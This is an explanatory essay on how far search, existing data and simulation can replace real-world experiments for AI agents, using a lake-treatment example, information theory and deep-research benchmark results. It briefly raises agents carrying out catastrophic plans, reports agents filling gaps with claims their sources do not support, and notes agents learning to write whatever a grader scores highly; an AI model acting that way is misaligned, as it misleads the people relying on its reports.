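# Search and tool use as a partial substitute for real-world feedback in reasoning agents

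## What feedback from the world gives an agent, and what could replace it

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a web search or a program, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Many goals people might give an agent involve things it cannot freely try out, such as a drug no patient has taken or a power grid repair that has to work the first time. The agent can still read documents, query data and run simulations before anyone acts. How well this substitutes for real-world trials affects how useful agents can be in science and engineering, and whether an agent could carry out a catastrophic plan that it could not rehearse.

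### How an agent works

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, on very large amounts of text and other data. Inference happens afterwards, when someone gives the trained model an input and it computes an output. The computation it uses on one task at this stage is called inference-time compute. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and longer chains require more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, attributes much of the recent progress in AI to this extra computation at the time of use and to better training after the first, largest stage.

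A model needs tools to get outside information. In a tool call, the model writes a short structured request, such as the name of a search engine and a query. The software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (2024) describes agents as language models that repeatedly use tools based on feedback from their environment, until they complete the task or reach a step limit. The programmer Willison (2025) recorded the company's shorter definition at one of its workshops: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

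### Two meanings of feedback

Feedback here means the feedback an agent gets while it works on a task. The model reads this feedback and can use it to revise its current plan, but its weights don't change. Models also get feedback during training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, and the rewards change the weights. That feedback comes before the task and mostly from other tasks, so a model may have had a million rewarded attempts at writing software and still have no observations of the particular lake it is now supposed to clean up.

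*Real-world feedback* here means the observed result of an action taken in the system the agent wants to affect. Anthropic's guide says that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at every step and counts the results of tool calls as ground truth, which is a little too broad for this question. An *intervention* is an action that sets part of a system to a chosen state, as opposed to observing the system.

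For a coding agent, there is little difference between a tool's result and real-world feedback, because running a program's tests tries out the program itself. Anthropic gives this as a reason why coding suits agents so well, but adds that people still have to check whether the code fits the larger system. Suppose instead that an agent has to plan how to clear algae from a town's lake using a chemical that binds the phosphorus the algae feed on. It runs a search and finds a paper about the chemical. The agent has observed the result of its search, but it hasn't tried the chemical in the lake.

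### What an experiment supplies

In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2018) says that an experiment requires intervening on a system and observing that same system, both in order to learn how it reacts. A potter who watches the clay and adjusts her hands gets real-world feedback, but she is normally not experimenting, because she uses what she learns only to make the pot. The agent would be doing the same if it dosed the lake, watched, and corrected the dose. To experiment, it could wall off one bay and dose that first to learn how it reacts.

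A test in the bay could show that the agent's model of the lake is wrong. For example, a dose that the model predicts will bind nearly all the phosphorus might bind only half. Interventions are good at exposing such errors because, as Beisbart points out, they create conditions that rarely or never occur in nature, and they let the experimenter vary one factor at a time. This tests the model under conditions for which it had no data.

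An experiment in the bay could also reveal a factor that nobody had listed. For example, carp might stir up the mud and release more phosphorus. They would affect the result even though the agent never asked about them and no one mentioned them. I think this kind of feedback is the hardest to replace, because a real system contains all of its own causes, including the ones missing from everybody's description of it.

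Finally, the trial shows whether the action was carried out as intended.

A plan based on sound chemistry can still fail because a pump clogs or a supplier delivers a weaker solution than the label states. Software agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task.

The conditions in an experiment often differ from those outside it, which makes the results hard to generalise. For example, wind mixes an open lake differently from a walled-off bay. A decisive experiment is therefore a useful idealisation.

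### Documents, data and simulation

Substitute evidence is evidence from documents, existing data or simulation that an agent uses in place of an experiment.

Documents can give an agent the results of other people's experiments. If a dozen towns have dosed their lakes and someone wrote up the results, the agent can correct its model with a few queries. It can also learn about carp if one of those towns had them and noticed their effect. Documents are probably the best place to find a factor the agent would never have thought to look for. But they describe other lakes and contain no information about this town's pump.

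Existing data can at least come from the lake in question. Suppose the town has measured the lake's water every month for twenty years. If the agent's model predicts clear water in dry summers and the record shows algae, the model is wrong, and the mismatch suggests that it is missing a factor, but not which one. But nobody dosed the lake during that time, so the agent has to infer the effect of dosing from data collected without it.

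A simulator is a program that computes how a system would respond to an action. Narrowly defined, a simulation works step by step through the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model (*Computer Simulations in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013, updated 2026). With a simulator, the agent can choose its own intervention and dose the simulated lake a thousand times. Beisbart denies that this is an experiment, because nobody intervenes on the real lake and observes it. He proposes that a simulation can *model* a possible experiment.

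The philosopher Parke argues that simulation is not inherently second best. She rejects the common beliefs that experiments in general support stronger inferences and that simulations cannot surprise researchers in the way experiments can. In her view, any advantage depends on the context. This seems right as far as it goes. A good simulation of a well-understood system may beat a sloppy field trial, and the implications of one's own assumptions can be very surprising. But if nobody programmed carp into the simulation, they will not appear in any of the thousand runs, and more runs cannot average away a bias that all of them share. Simulation can also rehearse the execution of a plan only in a limited way. It can show how bad a clogged pump would be, but the agent has to go to the lake to find out whether the pump is clogged.

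### How partial is a partial substitute?

Decision theory quantifies this as the value of information. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) takes from the statistician David Blackwell's 1951 work the basic idea that information has value relative to a decision and the actions it makes possible. A fact that could not change the choice has no value for that decision.

Let *V* stand for the expected payoff when the agent chooses as well as its evidence allows. Then:

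share of the gap closed = (*V* with substitute evidence − *V* with no new evidence) ÷ (*V* with a decisive experiment − *V* with no new evidence)

Health economists use the same quantities to decide whether a treatment needs another trial. A task force at ISPOR, a professional society in that field, calls the quantity in the top line the expected value of sample information and the one in the bottom line the expected value of perfect information.

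In the lake example, the agent gives its plan a 0.6 probability of working. Success has a value of +100, failure −100, and leaving the lake alone 0.

- Acting blind is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.
- With a decisive experiment, which for simplicity costs nothing, the town goes ahead only if the plan works. That is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the gap is 40.
- Now take a search that is right 75% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. A favourable result on a good plan has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and a favourable result on a bad plan has probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Acting only on a favourable result is worth 0.45 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 35.

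The search gains 15 of a possible 40, so it closes 37.5% of the gap.

If a botched treatment would poison the town's drinking water, the loss from failure rises from 100 to 1000. Acting blind would then be worth −340, so the agent should leave the lake alone and take 0. The decisive experiment is still worth 60. The search is as accurate as before, but acting on a favourable result is now worth 0.45 × 100 − 0.10 × 1000 = −55. The agent should not act whatever the search finds, so the search closes none of the gap.

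Other losses give a less obvious pattern:

| Loss if the plan fails | *V*, no new evidence | *V*, after the search | *V*, after a decisive experiment | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0% |
| 100 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 150 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| 300 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| 450 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% |

When failure does little harm, the search is also useless, because the agent may as well go ahead whatever it finds. The search helps most between these extremes, where the decision is close. So how far evidence substitutes for an experiment depends on the stakes as well as on the evidence's accuracy. At a loss of 1000, a search has to be right more than about 87% of the time to be useful. One that is right 95% of the time closes 62% of the gap at that loss, compared with 87.5% when the loss is 100.

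After a favourable result, the plan has an 82% chance of working, so an agent that follows a fixed rule such as "act when at least 80% sure" will go ahead in both cases. That is correct when the loss is 100, but when the loss is 1000 the agent should be 91% sure before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise confidence thresholds on similar grounds. Their agents decide whether to question a user by weighing the expected gain from the answer against the burden on the user. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions were burdensome. These agents questioned people rather than running searches, but the same calculation applies to search.

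In theory, a free search does no harm if the agent weighs the evidence correctly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, discusses the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. But suppose a search is right 75% of the time and the agent believes it is right 95% of the time. With 1000 at stake, the agent will act on a favourable result and expect a payoff of 37 from that policy. The true expected payoff is −55, so the agent would do better not to search.

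Which fact the agent looks up also matters a great deal. In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) imagines a firm bidding for a contract. The firm is unsure of its own cost, which lies between 0 and 1, and of its rivals' lowest bid, which lies between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid without further information earns 27/96 on average. Learning its own cost from a clairvoyant would raise that to 28/96, while learning the rivals' lowest bid would raise it to 54/96. The rivals' bid has only twice the range, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the firm can use it to control whether it wins. Howard treats the value of the clairvoyant's information as an upper limit on what any real experiment about the same fact could be worth.

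A recent benchmark, *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), applies this thinking to language-model agents. It gives an agent incomplete records and access to a person who knows the missing facts, and defines the value of each hidden fact by the regret that can follow from not knowing it. A solver computes that value, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The tasks include control cases in which the hidden fact does not change the best plan.

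Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, used Howard's bidding problem to estimate what analysis can do without an experiment. He considered a thorough study of the firm's own cost that would narrow the range without determining the exact figure. In his example, the study lifts expected profit from 0.28125 to 0.28472, while knowing the cost exactly would lift it to 0.29166. The study therefore closes a third of the gap. He also considered a cheaper method, drawing random samples from the model behind the study instead of working it through completely. He wrote that such sampling may capture most of the study's value at much lower cost, but will not be as valuable as the complete study.

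## What added computation can and cannot supply

An agent that thinks for longer, much like Matheson's firm studying its own costs, works through what it already has and makes no new observations. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, shows that there is a limit to what this can achieve.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose someone draws a playing card and a friend guesses its suit. The four suits are equally likely, so the friend's uncertainty is 2 bits (a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit). Learning that the card is red leaves two suits and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the colour carries 1 bit of information about the suit. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, uses this example to explain mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*.

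The friend can now think about the word "red" for as long as he likes, but he will still be choosing between hearts and diamonds. The data-processing inequality makes this general. Let *X* be an unknown fact, *Y* the data, and *Z* anything computed from the data, with or without the help of random numbers. Then:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

In words, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about an unknown fact.

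The proof uses two ways of adding up the information that *Y* and *Z* together carry about *X*. The total is just what *Y* carries, because *Z* comes from *Y* and adds nothing once *Y* is known. The same total is also what *Z* carries plus whatever *Y* adds, which can't be negative, so *Z* carries at most as much information about *X* as *Y* does.

### Why thinking longer seems unable to replace experiments

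A model computes its chain of thought from its weights and the text in its context, so it seems that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment.

For some questions, more computation cannot supply the missing information. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply the inequality to what they call arbitrary facts, such as a particular person's birthday, which nobody can work out from general patterns. If the training data never included the birthday, the model has no information about it, and asking a thousand times will not produce any. They also tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to search. One of them, o4-mini, wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting but was hardly more accurate.

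With a search tool, more computation raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on questions about hard-to-find facts from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged, while wrong answers increased by over 10%. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones know more facts, but the theorem applies to any fixed model that gets no outside information. Longer runs also did not help in some tests of predicting results in advance.

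The same limit applies to a tutor trying to diagnose a pupil's mistake in algebra. Two different misconceptions can lead to the same wrong answer. *Probe Before You Preach* shows that a model with only that answer gains no information about which misconception the pupil has, however long it reasons. To find out, the tutor has to look at the pupil's working or ask another question. (*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) does not claim that long reasoning makes the diagnosis worse, which would need a separate test.)

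### Where the argument fails

The inequality counts everything the data imply, including what nobody has worked out. An agent with limited computing power has not worked out everything its data imply, so it can still learn by thinking.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that encrypting a text does not change its mutual information with its subject, because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could break the code. An ordinary reader gets nothing from the text until it is decrypted. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define a measure that counts only what an observer with given limits can extract. Computation can increase this usable information, though it can never increase mutual information.

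Mathematical proof is the purest case of computation answering a question without new observations. The digits of 8,051 determine whether it is prime, so in information theory's terms there is no uncertainty left to remove. Most people still don't know the answer when they see the number, but they can calculate it. Since 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97, it is not prime.

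*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives AlphaZero as a larger example. The program started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became better than any person by playing against itself. The rules already implied everything it learned, so by the standard measures it gained almost no information. Finzi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that these measures miss something important. As Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, the inequality sets a ceiling, and below that ceiling a better search procedure can make more of the available information accessible.

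How much an agent can gain by thinking therefore depends on how much it can work out from the data it already has. AlphaZero had the complete and exact rules of chess, while the lake agent has only the town's incomplete and inexact records, so it will stop benefiting from more thinking much sooner than AlphaZero did.

It is not always obvious whether an agent lacks computation or information. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave a model 15 hard programming tasks. When the model wrote many independent attempts and a perfect checker picked the best, the success rate levelled off at 86.7%. When the model could see the results of running its code against tests and revise it, the rate reached 100%. Li and Shi attribute the gain to new information from outside the model. This explanation is only partly convincing. A program's text determines what it does on a given input, so running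 the code partly saves the model computation that it could have done itself. The tests add information only where they specify something that the task description left open. Li and Shi note that the inequality limits information, not the quality of the result, and they base their argument on the experiments.

### Swanson's fish oil

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold causes spasms in the blood vessels of the fingers and toes. Swanson, who was not a physician, got the idea from published papers, without examining any patients.

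One group of papers reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson based his argument on 34 articles from the first group and 25 from the second, and the two groups did not cite each other. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts that he analysed the titles by hand. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists several more that he found, including a link between magnesium and migraine. His work grew into the field of literature-based discovery.

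Looking up papers gives an agent new information if it has not read them. But Swanson formed his hypothesis without any new observations of patients or fish oil. If the data include everything already in print, his hypothesis came entirely from processing existing data.

Soon afterwards, researchers at Albany Medical College tested the idea by randomly assigning 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing who got which. In a letter to a journal, Swanson reported their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". He took this as support for his view that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge.

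The support is real but modest. PeaceHealth's patient guide, *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, reports a benefit in 5 of 11 people. It says fish oil helped people whose Raynaud's occurs by itself but not those who have it because of another disease. The chain from thick blood to fish oil does not distinguish between these groups, so it took a trial to find the difference. The trial's abstract, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), gives a somewhat different reason for expecting a benefit, which is that fish oil improves how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. A good result therefore does not confirm every link in Swanson's chain.

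Fish oil was one of many things indirectly connected to Raynaud's in the literature. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that ranked them all. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more refined measure. An agent working down either list would have had more than a thousand other candidates to test first.

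It is not entirely clear how Swanson avoided this problem. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes him starting from Raynaud's, moving to blood thickness, and arriving at fish oil, but according to the ranking study, he did not search in that open-ended way. If he already had fish oil in mind, the papers helped him support a guess, which is much easier than picking one out of a thousand.

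### More runs of a biased simulator

A simulator's output is also processed data, derived from the equations and measurements that went into the program, plus random numbers. More runs give a more precise estimate of what the simulator implies, but the lake may behave differently.

Suppose the agent wants to know how far a dose will lower the lake's phosphorus, in micrograms per litre. Its simulator is wrong by *b* on average, which is its bias. Single runs also scatter around the simulator's own average with a standard deviation of *s*. If the agent averages *n* independent runs, the expected square of its error is:

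mean squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

The scatter shrinks as runs accumulate, because high and low runs cancel out, but the bias stays.

Take *b* = 2 and *s* = 10, and compare the simulator with real trials that have the same scatter and no bias:

| Number of runs or trials | Mean squared error, simulator | Mean squared error, real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 25 | 8 | 4 |
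| 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4.01 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0 |

Unlimited simulation leaves an error of 4, the same as 25 real trials. This simulator is therefore quite valuable, since few towns could afford to treat 25 separate bays. In general, unlimited runs are as accurate as (*s*/*b*)² real trials. Halving the bias to 1 would raise that number to 100, while a bias of 5 would lower it to 4. A simulator is therefore most useful when its bias is small compared with the natural scatter of the real system. Trials in a walled-off bay would also have some bias.

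An agent may mistake a precise answer for an accurate one. After 10,000 simulated runs, the standard error (*s*/√*n*) is only 0.1, but the answer is still off by about 2. The agent can't learn this bias from more runs, but it can estimate it from a few real trials and subtract it, which is one reason to combine simulated and real data.

### When there is no shortcut

Even an unbiased simulator may need too much computation to be practical. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that even someone who knows a system's exact rules needs about as much computation to predict its outcome as the system itself goes through. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven thesis which holds that a predictor's computations can't be more sophisticated than those in nature.

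His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the colours of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon learned to predict the result. Under rule 30, which is just as short to write down, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation.

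Simulation can still predict an irreducible system. Applying rule 30 to 64 cells for 48 steps takes 3,072 small updates, which any computer can do in an instant. The models failed because they had to find a shortcut. Step-by-step simulation is impractical for very large real systems such as lakes, because no computer can track every alga and every grain of mud.

But the town only needs to know whether the water will be clear in August, not where each alga drifts. Wolfram himself says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can predict with limited effort, and that science mostly works in them. When he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, it predicted the simple parts well and the complicated parts only roughly, but a rough prediction is enough for many decisions.

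The Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, shows why coarse prediction can work. Finzi and colleagues note that its simple rules produce recognisable objects that move and interact in regular ways. An observer without enough compute to simulate every cell can track these objects instead. But an agent has to find a coarse description that works for its own system, and the feature it needs to predict may not be a predictable one.

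Sensitivity to starting conditions sets a further limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome. If an error doubles every day, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about one degree in ten days, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days. A faster computer would not extend it at all, because the agent lacks data about the present state and, by the data-processing inequality, computing on the data it has cannot add information about that state.

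Coarse features of a chaotic system are often predictable too. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer can still learn how often the system visits each of its states, even when it can't predict which state comes next. The lake agent could learn this way that heavy storms hit the town in one August out of five. That is enough to choose a month for the treatment, or to set money aside in case it fails. But if the town can dose the lake only once, the outcome may depend on whether a storm comes this August, which the agent can't predict in the spring with any amount of computation.

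## How deep-research agents search, and how well they find answers

Swanson found the link between Raynaud's and fish oil by working through article titles by hand. A deep-research agent, which searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations, can do similar reading in minutes. Documents can replace an experiment only to the extent that the agent finds the relevant ones and weighs them properly.

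### One run, step by step

Suppose the town asks its agent how well phosphorus-binding chemicals work in shallow lakes with carp. The agent first splits this into smaller questions, such as which towns have treated similar lakes and how clear the water was a year later. In some systems, one model then does all the work. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) describes others in which a planner assigns the parts to several sub-agents, which search, combine findings and check them.

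*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's process with only three actions. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short excerpts. A fetch returns the text of the page at one address. The third action is to stop. The agent can use what it reads on one page to find another. For example, if a council's report names the product it used, the agent can search for that name.

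Runs are often long. MiroThinker-30B, one of the models that Yu and colleagues tested, took about 47 steps per question on one benchmark. A quarter of those steps had a mechanical error, such as the model typing a web address into the search engine or a site blocking automated visitors. These errors often do little harm. On another set of questions, 72% of the steps contained one, but the model answered 63% of the questions correctly because it could usually try something else.

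A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a few hundred web pages can exceed that limit. Many agents therefore replace older text with a summary, which may leave out a detail that matters later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's flagship model, describes an alternative for long coding sessions, in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier text for anything they omit.

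The agent also has to decide when to stop searching. In principle, it should stop when nothing it is likely to find would change the town's decision enough to justify another search. The three-action loop doesn't include this calculation, so the model follows patterns learned in training, up to a step limit. It then writes the report from the pages it has collected.

### Training on answers that a program can check

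Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, they collect questions with short, known answers, and the model tries each question several times using real search tools. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to label individual searches as good or bad. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful runs, including when to stop.

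This works best for questions that are hard to answer but easy to grade, such as "In which year did this town first treat its lake?" A question like "Do these four trials, two of which had no untreated lake for comparison, justify treating ours?" is hard to grade because no short answer settles it. An agent that notices the missing comparison earns nothing extra. Because every training question needs a single correct answer, the agent also gets little practice with good sources that disagree.

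When only the final answer is rewarded, a flawed run that ends in the right answer earns the full reward. On the XBench-DS benchmark, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, but Yu and colleagues found only 19 of its runs free of errors, so at least 22 runs succeeded despite an error. In most of the flawed runs, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence. Some of these may have been harmless shortcuts by a model that already knew the answer, and the judge was also a model, GPT-5, which may have made mistakes. Still, rewarding only final answers would teach an agent to repeat its errors. Yu and colleagues suggest also rewarding good intermediate reasoning, coverage of the evidence and recovery from failed actions.

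Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train agents to write reports, as *O-Researcher* (2026) does. But someone or something has to grade the reports, and the agent will learn to write whatever the grader scores highly.

### Finding one fact

Yu and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people often conflate. In *deep search*, the agent looks for a specific fact that is hard to find. In *deep research*, it reconciles many sources and writes an analytical report. Both tasks use the same tools, but an agent's success at one is a fairly weak predictor of its success at the other.

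The best-known test of deep search is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. According to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a page that tracks results, it has 1,266 questions with short, easily verified answers. A typical question gives a set of clues about an unnamed person or thing, and finding a candidate that fits all of them can take hours.

| System | Reported | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
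| OpenAI Deep Research | 2025 | Research agent | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | Research agent | 68.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Several agents | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | July 2026 | Four parallel agents | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | One agent | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Up to 500 steps | 92.1% |
| LongCat-2.5 | November 2026 | Up to 1,024 rounds | 91.9% |

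The 2025 scores come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. The later ones are developers' own figures, listed by OpenAI, LLM Reference and the leaderboard site Steel.dev. Developers choose their own tools and budgets, so the ranking at the top means little. Even with identical setups, chance could move a score near 91% by about 1.6 points in either direction. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with a budget of 25 search turns, which gives some outside support to the general level of the developers' scores.

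High scores no longer require a very large model, either. Steel.dev lists AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, at 84.0%.

An agent's score depends partly on its search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so that researchers can change one component at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with an older search method called BM25, and 70.1% with a newer method, while making fewer searches.

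The errors Yu and colleagues catalogued come from weaker agents. MiroThinker-30B answered 17 of 100 BrowseComp questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 15. MiroThinker wrote many vague or repetitive queries in 47 runs, and GPT-5-mini did so in 41. GPT-5-mini gave up early in 20 runs, compared with 4 for MiroThinker, but MiroThinker more often overlooked evidence it had already retrieved. Agents that score above 90% must make these errors much less often, at least on this kind of question.

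### Searching or remembering

Some of the success on BrowseComp comes from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right with no tools and four attempts at each. In another test, six models could search a collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. All six did worse than they had without search, averaging 6.2% instead of 26.1%.

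*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess from memory and use the web to confirm the guess. More than half of the agents' queries started from an idea that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved.

This is less serious than it sounds. People also search with a guess in mind, as Swanson may have done with fish oil. The altered collection contained documents chosen because they were misleadingly similar to the right ones, and an agent that drops a guess it can't confirm may be acting sensibly. More worryingly, when a search did return supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

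The researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, so that models couldn't answer them from memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for either set. The models tested date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the gap matters for the lake agent, because it can't recall last month's water measurements from memory either.

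### Grading a report

There is no single right answer to compare a report with, so benchmarks use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader, usually another language model, checks one at a time. The results depend heavily on who writes the rubric.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 PhD-level tasks that experts supplied in 22 fields. For each task, a model sets criteria for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, then scores the agent's report relative to a reference report. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the references as expert reports, but according to an earlier version of *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's Gemini Deep Research generated them. Gemini's agent scored 48.9 out of 100. A score near 50 therefore seems to indicate a report about as good as an AI report from April 2025, rather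 than half marks.

Yu and colleagues ran two open research systems on these tasks. The first, using GPT-5, scored 53.6, and the second, using the smaller Step-3.5-Flash, scored 48.0. When they examined how each report was produced, they found no errors in 44 of 100 runs by the first system, compared with 13 by the second. In 51 runs the first system drifted away from the original question, while in 80 runs the second filled gaps with claims its sources didn't support. GPT-5 also judged these errors, which may have favoured the system built on it. For a town about to dose its lake, an invented result is probably much worse than a digression, but the overall scores hardly reflect that difference. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) similarly criticises scoring only the finished report, because this gives little idea of how well the agent searched and reasoned.

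Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write all the criteria, 2,593 of them for 101 tasks. The writers had strong technical backgrounds but were not specialists in each topic. Every criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The grader gives a verdict of 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

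score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

One task is to judge whether social media has done more good than harm. Three of its criteria give 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, 3 for mentioning regulation, and −4 for sweeping claims without citations. A report that covers five areas, doesn't mention regulation, and gets half the penalty for a few uncited sweeping claims scores 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 out of a possible 8, or 37.5%.

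Among the versions available in 2025, Gemini Deep Research scored highest at 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's agent at 66.4% and Perplexity's at 56.6%. Sharma and colleagues attribute 45–50% of the failures to agents either overlooking unstated requirements or failing to combine information from several sources. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment will expect to read about side effects, even if they didn't ask about them.

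Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 draft checklists for their 100 tasks, which experts then corrected. Of the 17 systems they tested, Grok-4 Heavy met the most checklist items, at 89.3%, but its analysis was hardly deeper than that of Open Deep Research, an open-source system that met only 65.3%. Wang and colleagues call most of these systems "deep searchers" rather than deep researchers.

The best evidence on what searching adds comes from Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*. They turned 50 difficult exam questions into report tasks and graded every report on the same 101 items, from 1 to 10. They also checked claims against the sources each report cited. Because they tested the same models with and without web search, the effect of searching is visible:

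| Model | Web search | Meets the request | Sound analysis | Reliable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 5.57 | 6.18 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5.57 | 6.08 | 5.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.96 | 5.48 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 4.52 | 5.13 | 7.03 |

With search, the information was much better supported, but the analysis was slightly worse. Han and colleagues suggest that a lot of outside material can make the argument less clear. The choice of tasks may also have contributed, since reasoning alone helps a lot with an exam question but would help less with a question about one particular lake.

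### Whether automatic graders can be trusted

Automatic graders agree with people fairly well on narrow questions. On Wang and colleagues' measures, agreement ranged from 82% on whether a report contradicts itself to 100% on coverage. When the grader gave a single overall mark from 0 to 10, agreement fell below 60%, and the models tended to judge a report favourably and then overlook its errors.

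Sharma and colleagues measured how closely the grader agreed with human experts using an F1 score, where 1 means they always matched. The score was between 0.72 and 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts, but 0.53 to 0.57 when the grader could also answer "partly". Having a language model expand the human-written criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 20 points.

In DEER, the correlation between automatic and expert scores was 0.64 when the grader judged only overall quality, and 0.62 when it used the detailed rubric. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the grader was also given expert-written guidance on what a good report on each topic should contain, which is close to the 0.81 between two human experts. Experts can't write such guidance for a question they haven't worked out themselves.

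### What a high score means for the lake

Every BrowseComp answer is a fact that someone has already observed and put on the web, and the agent's task is to find it. A score above 90% shows that agents have become very good at finding feedback that other people have recorded, but not that they can manage without feedback.

An agent answering a BrowseComp question can also use the clues to check whether it has found the answer, because a wrong candidate usually fails to fit at least one of them. The lake agent cannot check its prediction this way, because no web page can confirm it before someone doses the water.

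The earlier lake calculation shows roughly how much an agent gains from better searching. Suppose that the published trials are right about this lake 75% of the time, that the agent's answer is no better than a coin toss if it fails to find them, and that 100 is at stake either way. OpenAI Deep Research had an early BrowseComp score of 51.5%. An agent that finds the trials that often closes about 7% of the gap between acting blind and running a decisive experiment. At GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%, it closes about 32%. An agent that always found the trials would close 37.5%, so most of the possible gain from better searching has already happened. Closing more than that would require evidence that is right about this lake more often.

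## Whether the cited sources support what deep-research reports say

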